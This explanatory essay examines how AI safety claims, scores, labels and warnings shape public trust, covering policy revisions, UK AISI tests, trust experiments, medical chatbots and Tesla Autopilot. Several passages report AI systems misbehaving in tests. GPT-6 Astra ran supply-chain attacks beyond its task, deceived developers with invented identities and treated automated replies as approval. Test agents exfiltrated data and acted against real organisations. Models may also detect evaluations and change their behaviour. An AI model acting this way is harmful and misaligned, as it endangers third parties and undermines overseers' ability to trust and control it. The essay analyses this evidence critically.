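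Developers sometimes caution against reading too much into their own safety results. Six days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations in its documentation, so anyone who read it only on launch day missed the fuller warning. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI now warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It says readers should also consider the failures that remain, the limits of its monitoring and the signs that the model can recognise a test.

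### A promise taken as a fact

Some safety claims are about what a company will do in the future, which no test of a model can confirm. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind a model's capabilities. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version without that commitment.

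Anthropic justified easing its safety restrictions partly by arguing that some of its commitments make sense only if other developers match them. Otherwise it would fall behind, which it thinks would itself be bad for safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

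Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider any AI developer's safety commitments worthless. One Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions said that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But the insider concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

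Both sides can be right about the facts. The old policy accurately described what Anthropic intended at the time, and a careful reader could have found the warning. Someone who concluded "Anthropic will stop if its models become too dangerous" had treated an intention with an exit clause as a prediction. Whether that was the reader's fault depends on how prominent the exit clause was next to the pledge. The stated reasons also affect how much anyone should rely on the next pledge. Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the commitment, so pressure from them was foreseeable, and a promise that lapses under foreseeable pressure offers little protection.

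People could also read too much into the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, but turned some future requirements, including a very demanding level of security, into recommendations for the whole industry. A headline about a dropped safety promise might lead customers to think that Claude had become more dangerous that day, but nothing in the revision made it so. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework", which describes the old version equally well.

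### Claims that overstate danger

The same mechanisms can make an AI system look more dangerous than the evidence shows. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's release. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

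All of this happened in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the 29.2% is not the rate at which a customer's copy of Astra attacks strangers. When AISI rewrote its instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only "occasionally". A reader who combined the headline with the main figure might wrongly think that Astra had defied a clear order in 29.2% of runs.

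AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and changed its behaviour, though nobody knows in which direction. A model might take more liberties when it thinks nothing is real, or fewer when it thinks someone is watching. Astra also often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This is still concerning, but it is a different failing from ignoring people altogether.

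It would also be a mistake to dismiss the result as "only a simulation". On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Agents in a routine test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. AISI stresses that these agents had open internet access and no filters, unlike the models the public uses. Still, the attempt was real, which makes AISI's cautious conclusion that Astra might try such things outside a simulation fairly plausible.

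A December test shows how caveats can make a result look more or less alarming. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had expected to withstand every model released in 2026. The fastest run took five hours, but the median was about 15. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the attack was easier because the network had no security team to respond, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

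AISI also thinks the models can probably do more than it observed, since it gave them no human help and a limited budget. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the deputy technology chief of the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the official also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

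Small samples make alarming results uncertain too. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which by the same reasoning as the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to about 22%. But a model that succeeds about four times out of five is nearly as worrying as one that always does. The result for the earlier GPT-6 Astra has a more serious gap. It succeeded in every run it completed, but a reader would also need to know how many runs it didn't complete to judge how good it is.

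Readers can also mistake the limit of a test for a leap in the model's ability. In May 2026, METR's time-horizon chart put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, and some people online concluded that AI had "broken" the chart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the model had only exhausted METR's tasks at the 50% success level. At 80% or 95%, the same tasks could still have shown its limits. He also objects to extending the curve indefinitely, which he compares to expecting a baby who doubles in weight in a few months to keep doing so until college.

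### Is alarm a form of marketing?

In spring 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking and held it back from general release. Some critics saw this as a sales technique. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls it "Scare, hype, release". He compares it with OpenAI's 2019 announcement that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, after which OpenAI released it anyway. Several people who signed that announcement went on to work at Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports the same charge from the head of OpenAI, who had an interest in making it because he sells a competing product.

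A warning that a model could break into almost anything also advertises how capable the model is. The warning may attract investors and customers, and it can encourage governments to let only a few trusted companies work on such systems.

When a company is accused of withholding a product for attention, the usual reply is that it would be unlikely to give up so much money for that alone. *Against credulous AI hype* quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who argued that Mythos could have pushed Anthropic's yearly revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the company had given this up because of the risk. The post questions his argument. Wiblin gave no source for his estimate, and he didn't consider that Mythos might not have been ready for release, in which case Anthropic gave up very little. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a particular reason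 to impress investors.

Much therefore depends on whether Anthropic could have sold the model at the time, which outsiders can't easily find out. The later release isn't evidence either way, because a company would eventually release the model whether it had exaggerated the danger or spent the intervening months building safeguards.

By Goldman's reasoning about testimony, a company's warning can be weak evidence of danger without being worthless. If the company would issue a warning with a probability of 90% when its model is dangerous and 60% when it isn't, the warning multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.5. An outside tester with less to gain can provide much stronger evidence. AISI did so when it evaluated Mythos Preview and found significant improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps, which supports Anthropic's claim that the model was an advance in hacking. The finding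 doesn't show that the model was too dangerous to sell, because that also depends on the safeguards and on how well the likely victims can defend themselves.

In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport proposes that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them. This is a sensible rule for forming beliefs, and it applies to reassuring claims as much as to frightening ones. It is harder to follow for people who must act before the check is done, such as a hospital IT manager. She may not need to settle whether the claims are true, though. After the December test, the NCSC advised finding and fixing vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, keeping tested backups and taking outdated systems offline. These steps would be worth taking even if the warnings about AI were exaggerated, and the agency admitted that none of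 them were new.

### Safety-washing

Critics who think a company exaggerates its concern for safety often accuse it of safety-washing. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined after seeing hotels ask guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake. He suspected that the hotels' real purpose was to save on laundry. In the early 2020s, writers on online forums about AI risk adapted the term to describe a company leading people to believe falsely that its product is safe, or that safety is one of its priorities. Ren and colleagues later used "safety-washing" more narrowly, for gains in capability presented as progress on safety.

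Safety-washing, in the broad sense, does not require a false statement. A company might set up a safety team and feature it in interviews, but give it no power to delay a launch. The company might work on whichever safety problem is most convenient. Or it might call a model "safe" because the model avoids offensive language, while its audience is worried about biological weapons.

One objection to accusations of safety-washing is that they require a standard that doesn't exist. To show that a company makes itself look safer than it is, a critic has to know how safe it is. A power company's emissions can be measured in tonnes, and farms can apply for animal-welfare certificates with published criteria. No comparable measure covers AI systems as a whole, and experts disagree about which dangers matter most. A critic who fears human extinction may call a company's work on bias safety-washing,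 while someone denied a loan by a biased system may say the same of the company's talk of extinction.

The objection works against sweeping judgments of a company, but much less well against criticism of particular claims. The FTC didn't need a theory of safe AI to compare 98% with 53%. Nor does anyone need one to ask Pieces what it meant by "severe", or to notice that 998 answers are missing from a score. The word also suggests a motive, often without support from these cases. Gemma-4's 100% came from a line in a scoring program, and as far as anyone knows, nobody intended to deceive.

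## Do people adjust their trust to scores, labels and warnings?

A misleading safety claim does harm only if people act on it. Surveys can't show whether they do, but experiments provide better evidence. Researchers give randomly chosen groups the same AI system with different information about it, such as an accuracy figure, a certificate or a warning, and compare the groups. Some experiments use questionnaires to measure stated trust, while others measure reliance, such as how often people follow the system's advice. A warning can lower stated trust without changing reliance, so the two need separate evidence.

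### A score of 50% still raised reliance

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fake ones invented by paid writers. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, while a simple machine-learning program was right 87% of the time. Each group had 80 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Every worker judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

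Seeing the program's verdicts raised people's accuracy to 61.9%. When the screen also showed that the program was about 87% accurate, their accuracy reached 74.6%. The score helped, but people could have reached about 87% by copying the program every time.

Lai and Tan then changed only the stated accuracy, telling some groups that the program was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. These figures were false, because the program's verdicts were the same as before. With two possible answers, a program that is right half the time is no better than guessing, so people who believed the 50% figure had no reason to follow it. Reliance (the share of reviews on which people gave the program's answer) fell only slightly as the stated accuracy fell. People who saw the 50% figure still followed the program more often than people who saw no figure.

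Lai and Tan think people have trouble interpreting percentages. As evidence, they report that reliance dropped by about 10% when they added that 50% accuracy means being correct "5 out of 10 times", which left it statistically indistinguishable from reliance without any figure. But a number might also raise reliance by making a program look carefully examined. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the program raised reliance to 78.7%, and highlighting random words raised it to 73.4%. The random highlights contained no information, so people must have been responding partly to the presence of detail.

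The effect of the 50% figure is strange, but it would have done little harm even if the figure had been true. People were right 51.1% of the time without help, so copying a program that was right 50% of the time would have meant about one fewer correct answer in every hundred. The program was actually right 87% of the time, so people who disregarded the low figure did better. To find out how much harm an uninformative score can do, researchers would need to attach one to a program that is less accurate than its users.

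Other experiments have had mixed results on whether a score raises reliance. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022), a study with more than 1,560 participants, found that people agreed with an AI detector more often when they knew how accurate it was. But in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), an earlier experiment on deceptive text, an accuracy statement and a set of guidelines did not significantly increase trust.

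### A true score helped people resist a poor adviser

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) found in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a study of 545 Americans, that a score can also reduce people's reliance on an AI. Participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. They first guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and chose whether to keep or switch each answer. They earned a $3 bonus if their final answer to a randomly chosen transcript was correct.

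The AI's guesses came from OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. Only half of the groups learned the adviser's score before deciding.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score shown | Final accuracy, score hidden | Final accuracy, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
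| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

Each adviser came with its own five transcripts, so final accuracy is comparable only within a row. Seeing the score significantly reduced switching to the two weaker advisers and made no significant difference with the best one. On average, people who didn't see a score thought the AI had got three out of five right, whichever adviser they had. This seems to explain the difference, since a score of 60% matched that expectation and scores of 20% and 40% fell below it.

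Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure protects people from poor advisers, but the evidence is mixed. With the worst adviser, people who saw the score finished at 25%, and those who didn't finished at 26%. The benefit appears only when these results are compared with people's own first guesses. Those who saw the score stayed level, while those who didn't dropped five points. The group that didn't see the score must therefore have started at roughly 31%, about six points ahead, before anyone had seen an adviser. Comparing results with first guesses fairly measures what the advice did to each group, but a group that happens to start higher also has more room to drop.

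Disclosing the AI's accuracy did not help people who trusted it too little. Always taking the best adviser's answer would have made them right 60% of the time, but even people who knew this gave correct final answers only 46% of the time. On average, they were also about 60% confident in their own guesses, although only about 37% of those guesses were correct. An accurate score therefore corrected people's overtrust in the AI but not their overconfidence in themselves. In 14% of cases, people even switched to an adviser they knew had been right once in five attempts, which is worse than picking at random.

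### Why the experiments point in different directions

The two studies differ in ways that could explain why a low score raised reliance in one and reduced it in the other. In the game-show experiment, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so they had an answer to return to if they doubted the AI. In the hotel experiment, the program's verdict appeared with the review, and many workers may never have formed an opinion themselves. The studies also measured reliance differently. Lai and Tan counted every answer that matched the program's, including those that people would have given anyway, while Bhattacharya and colleagues counted only changes of mind.

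The low scores also meant different things. A score of 50% roughly matched people's own performance on the reviews, but 20% was worse than random choice and far below what people had expected of an AI. The game-show participants read that the AI had been right "in one of the five sets", followed by the percentage, which is close to the wording that reduced reliance in Lai and Tan's experiment.

A reasonable guess from these studies is that a low score reduces reliance when people expected better, can picture what the number means, and have their own answer. But neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so they don't show which matters most.

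### What people learn from using a system

People who see a system's score usually go on to use the system and see how well it performs. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested both influences in large randomised experiments. They measured how often laypeople revised their predictions to match a model's and how much they said they trusted it. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust, and a high stated accuracy lost some of its effect once people saw the model do worse in practice.

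*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) also found that observed accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. The study compared classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) that were right 3%, 76% or 97% of the time, and varied how faithfully the accompanying explanations reflected the program's workings. People trusted a more accurate classifier more than a less accurate one, whichever type of explanation came with each.

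People notice some errors more than others, so experience with a system is not a reliable corrective to a misleading score. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 people a fictitious classifier that decided whether a sentence was about a laptop or a jacket. Three versions were each right 73% of the time. One made its mistakes on easy sentences, such as a request for "lots of pockets and a hood", another on difficult ones, and the third on sentences that nobody could classify, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". People rated the version that failed on easy sentences as significantly less accurate than the others. Even a perfect classifier got lower ratings when some of its sentences were impossible to judge. A system that errs only where its users can't check the answer may therefore seem better than one with the same score and more obvious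 mistakes.

### Why accuracy experiments are a weak guide to safety scores

None of these experiments showed people a safety evaluation. Their scores measured how often a tool was right on the participant's task, and in the game-show study the score covered the same five transcripts the participant was judging. A safety score usually comes from situations unlike the reader's own. It may also concern harm to someone else, such as whether a chatbot refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, so the reader has less reason to care about it and no guess of their own to compare it with.

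It is also harder to learn about a model's safety from experience. If a model fails once in 1,000 conversations, a person who has 100 conversations with it has about a 90% chance of never seeing a failure (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If it fails once in 10,000 conversations, the chance is 99%. The first model fails ten times as often as the second, but most users of either would conclude that it never fails. Yin and colleagues found that experience weakens the effect of a stated score, but this probably applies much less to rare errors than to ones people see every day, such as bad translations.

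The evidence that random highlights and a figure of 50% can make a program more persuasive may carry over better. A percentage in a launch announcement may have the same effect, whatever it measures. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing people either real safety results for two AI agents or no results, and recording how many of their own files they let each agent open.

### Labels and certificates

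Most customers will never see a score, but they may see a word or a seal that stands for one. Some philosophers argue that only people can deserve trust and that a machine can at most be reliable. If they are right, calling a car "trustworthy" could lead drivers to treat it like a person. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, tested whether the choice of word matters. They gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", attributed to experts, and then three short stories about AI that helps drivers plan a route, park and steer.

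The word made little difference, with only two of 13 outcomes differing significantly. People who read "trustworthy" expected the AI to be easier to use and rated it as more benevolent. With 13 independent tests and no real effects, two or more would come out significant by chance about 14% of the time, so these two results could be due to chance. The higher rating for benevolence fits the philosophers' worry, but Dorsch and Deroy had predicted the opposite. The experiment also had no group without a label, so it can't show whether either word is better than none. All 13 outcomes were opinions about imagined cars.

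Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, compared much stronger forms of assurance. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest as much of it as they liked. One group had a human adviser, and another had an AI adviser with no quality label. A third had the same AI adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a testing agency that Germans know from car inspections. The fourth had an AI adviser with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property for every possible input. Such a proof could guarantee, for example, that the AI never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious customer, which no number of successful tests can guarantee.

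| Adviser | Stated trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no label | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The paper's subtitle suggests, with a question mark, that verification might be irrelevant to trust "yet decisive for investment behavior", but its results don't support a decisive effect on investment. Differences between the three AI advisers were not significant for trust (p = 0.52) or for investment (p = 0.54). The median investment was €15,000 higher for the verified adviser, but a test based on ranks, which suits such uneven data better than a comparison of averages, also found no significant difference.

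Verification could still moderately increase the average investment. Based on the spread of the investments, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from roughly −€3,000 to +€12,000. The investments were also only stated intentions, because no participant had €100,000 at stake.

The wording of the labels may explain part of the result. The certificate came with a note that it did not ensure that the AI worked correctly, and the proof came with a note that it did not ensure appropriate processes. These notes were accurate, but they gave people a reason not to be impressed, and a company selling a real product would probably leave them out.

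Participants' trust did change substantially when they learned how their adviser had performed. At the end, half learned that it had gained 10% a year, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. A single investment result is weak evidence about an adviser, since it depends heavily on the market, but it is easy to understand. Almost no customer can check a proof, even though it is strong evidence.

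Earlier research on labels is mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite two experiments in which labels had no effect on trust, one on online shopping in 2008 and one on AI certification in 2024, but also a later shopping study in which seals increased trust. According to one theory, a label helps only up to a tipping point, beyond which people already trust the product enough. In another account of the same theory, labels work best on products that people find moderately trustworthy. The AI adviser scored 3.16 out of 5 without a label, near the middle of the scale, but adding labels still had no detectable effect.

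In a survey that Tausch and colleagues cite, about 71% of investors who had used an automated adviser called professional certification very important in choosing one. Even sincere answers may not predict how a seal affects a decision. Seals that do influence people can also mislead them. In 1999 researchers found that shoppers took WebTrust, a seal for a website's business and security practices, as a sign that the products were good. A customer could take a certificate for an AI company's data security to mean that its chatbot gives safe advice.

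People's trust in a label may depend as much on who issues it as on what it certifies. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people prototype labels that graded AI models on accuracy and use of resources, modelled on the energy ratings for household appliances. One person compared using them to shopping for a washing machine and called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The interviewees' trust depended largely on the credibility of the issuing body, but they disagreed on whether developers could certify their own models or an outsider should. Most of the 16 worked with AI and only one was a beginner, so they may be more comfortable with self-certification than the general public, most of whom tell pollsters they want independent testers.

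### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

Warnings, unlike certificates, are meant to make people trust a product less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In total, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

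All participants talked to the same chatbot, but the groups differed in what they saw above the conversation. One group saw no banner, and another saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third read a warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". The last group read the same warning plus a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being. After eight exchanges, participants rated the chatbot and said how far they had been in the right and whether they should do something to repair the conflict, such as apologise.

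Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The two explicit warnings slightly lowered several ratings of the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary).

| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
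|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

These effects are small. The largest in the table is a drop in trust of 0.18 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person shown a warning has a 55% chance of trusting the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person not shown one, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing. The formula for this chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the drop in standard deviations.

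Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but not how much it influences them. Their figures support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. The drop in people's belief that they were in the right (0.08 to 0.09) was almost as large as the drop in perceived objectivity (0.11), although only the second was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to treat an influence as unchanged only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four results for the explicit warnings, only the stronger warning's effect on the intention to repair the conflict met this standard. The intervals for people's belief that they were in the right still include improvements of 0.19 and 0.20.

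It is safer to conclude that the warnings had at most a small effect on influence. Even this relies on what participants said they should do, because nobody checked whether they later apologised. Every participant also talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the flattery influenced people without a warning. Ibrahim and colleagues rely instead on earlier studies in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict than neutral ones did.

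A banner also shows everyone the same warning throughout. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that respond to the conversation. A browser extension sends each chatbot reply to a different company's model, which checks it for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. If the model finds a problem, a coloured marker appears under the reply, and users can click it to see which words caused concern and why. In a two-week test with 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude, the extension recorded problems silently in the first week and displayed them in the second.

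In a study by Elangovan and colleagues, nearly all participants said they had become more aware of potential harms from AI, and many found the extension useful. But greater awareness did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour. The extension flagged 43.2% of replies in the first week and 43.9% in the second, so there is no sign that people learned to steer their conversations towards safer answers.

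The study could easily have missed a real change or shown a false one. It had no control group, so any difference between the weeks could be due to the passage of time. Only 45 of 134 eligible people completed it, and they earned up to $40 for giving feedback on the warnings, which gave them an unusual reason to read them. More than two in five replies were flagged, mostly for minor problems, so users may also have stopped taking the warnings seriously. The warnings were often debatable, too. On 100 conversations that the researchers had labelled, the auditing model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time on whether there was any problem, and a second human annotator's matched 71% of the time.

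### Distrusting the company and using the product

Many people tell pollsters they distrust AI companies and then use the companies' products. People can do both, because they can distrust a company's leaders without distrusting everything the company makes. None of these experiments asked participants about a developer, so they don't show how much distrust of a company carries over to its products.

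Bhattacharya and colleagues offer the best-tested explanation of why people follow a system they have doubts about. In their model, a person compares the AI with herself:

follow the AI if pₑ > pᵢ

Here pₑ is how often a person expects the AI to be right, and pᵢ is how often she expects to be right on her own. When she learns the AI's true accuracy, it replaces pₑ. Someone who thinks a chatbot is wrong 40% of the time may still follow it on a tax question if she thinks she would be wrong more often. Consistent with this, people switched more often when they were less confident, when they found a transcript harder and when they expected more of the AI. Those are only correlations, but the researchers assigned the scores at random, so disclosing them very probably caused the drop in reliance on the weaker advisers.

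It is harder to explain why a warning would lower trust in a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through people's feelings, which a warning aimed at their judgement doesn't change. In their experiment, participants who saw a warning felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't. This is what we would expect if they are right, but testing the explanation would require comparing a chatbot that agrees with users coldly to one that agrees warmly.

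They also suggest that people may accept a general warning as true of other users but not of themselves. The browser extension roughly tests this idea, because it marked particular sentences in a person's own conversation. If warnings failed only because they were general, these markers should have changed behaviour, but they had no discernible effect. This is only slight evidence against the idea, because there were 45 users and no control group.

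A third suggestion is that a warning gives people a false sense of understanding the system, which makes them more willing to rely on it. In the investment experiment, people with the verified adviser did feel they understood it better than people with the unlabelled one (3.30 versus 2.95 on a five-point scale), but they did not trust it more or invest significantly more with it.

Habit and the lack of an alternative could matter more than any of these, but none of the experiments measured them. Participants in the game-show study were free to keep their own answers. An employee whose company has replaced its help desk with a chatbot may distrust the developer and believe the on-screen warning, but still have nobody else to ask.

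## What harm follows when trust and safety do not match?

Participants in the experiments on scores and labels could lose at most a small bonus. Outside those experiments, someone who trusts an AI system too much may follow bad medical advice or stop watching the road, and someone who trusts it too little may ignore a correct diagnosis or a justified alarm. The evidence for these harms is uneven. A jury has held a carmaker partly responsible for a death, but the main medical study used invented patients, and the news study counted wrong answers without tracking what happened to people who read them.

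### Medical advice

In a randomised study separate from their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Some participants could consult one of three language models, while a control group could not. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as whether to see a doctor. According to a revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024), the models did well when tested alone. But people who used them chose the right action no more often than the control group and were worse at naming relevant conditions.

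A model's score on a medical test doesn't show how well users will do with its help, because the test removes most of what can go wrong. The tester gives the model every relevant fact and marks its answer, but a patient has to know which symptoms to mention, recognise the right suggestion and act on it. Bean and colleagues found that users and the model exchanged incomplete information, and that users had difficulty using the model's suggestions.

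Suppose a user mentions the decisive symptom 70% of the time, the model is then right 95% of the time, and the user follows a correct suggestion 70% of the time:

0.70 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.47

These rates are invented, but they show how a model that scores 95% could lead to the right decision less than half the time. Even a perfect model would lead to the right decision only 49% of the time, so a developer could announce a higher test score that hardly benefits its users.

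Lack of medical training is only part of the problem. In a trial with 50 physicians, Goh and colleagues found that access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own. A trial of that size could miss a moderate benefit, but it does not support the idea that experts automatically get the full benefit of a good model.

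Users in the study by Bean and colleagues could have gone wrong by trusting the model too little as well as too much. A user who rejects a correct suggestion trusts the model too little, and the overall results don't separate these users from those who followed bad advice. The study is strong evidence that the score a model gets on its own overstates how much it helps the public, but weaker evidence of harm, since nobody in it was ill.

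Tests without users can still show which mistakes a chatbot tends to make. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots judged from a single message how urgently its writer needed care. They were good at recognising emergencies but tended to recommend more urgent care than necessary (over-triage). But other AI models wrote the messages, and a distressed person might leave out the detail that makes the case an emergency.

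### Driving with "Autopilot"

Carmakers that sell driver assistance, like chatbot developers, offer a system that works most of the time and expect the user to notice when it doesn't. With a Level 2 system, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must pay attention the whole time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, studied what drivers infer from the names of such systems. *What's in a name?* reports that researchers surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone in 2018 and asked each about two of five names, chosen at random, without mentioning the carmakers or describing the systems. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of drivers asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for the other names. Six percent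 thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3% for the others.

About 800 people answered questions about each name, so chance can hardly explain a gap of 15 points. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the people asked about Autopilot were more trusting to begin with. But some of them probably knew that Autopilot was Tesla's system, so their answers may reflect Tesla's publicity as well as the name.

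Consumer Watchdog's *Misconceptions about Tesla's Autopilot feature were found to be especially common* reports Tesla's objection that the survey was not of Tesla owners. The 48% therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how owners behave, but a name should also be clear to people deciding whether to buy. Experience doesn't always correct the misunderstanding. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a later survey of regular users of three systems, including Autopilot. The owners of the three systems differed in age and sex, so that survey can't show how much of their behaviour was due to the name.

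In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had also advertised trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, but the DMV first gave the company 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot". In February, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had avoided the suspension by dropping the name from its marketing in California. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

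Tesla has sued to overturn the DMV's finding. In Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), the company argues that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous. It also said, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), that "not one single customer came forward" with a complaint. A customer who misunderstood the name might never find out, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody was misled. But Tesla has a point about harm, because the finding concerns what the words convey and doesn't establish that a driver relied on them and crashed.

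A lawsuit over a crash in Florida comes closer to showing harm from misplaced trust. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. He also acknowledged knowing that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that he was responsible for stopping at signs. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph.

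There is little evidence about where he got his expectations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), no evidence showed that he had seen Tesla's commercial about a car "driving itself" or heard what its chief executive, Elon Musk, said about the model. He had probably watched videos online, including one of drivers with their hands off the wheel. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot.

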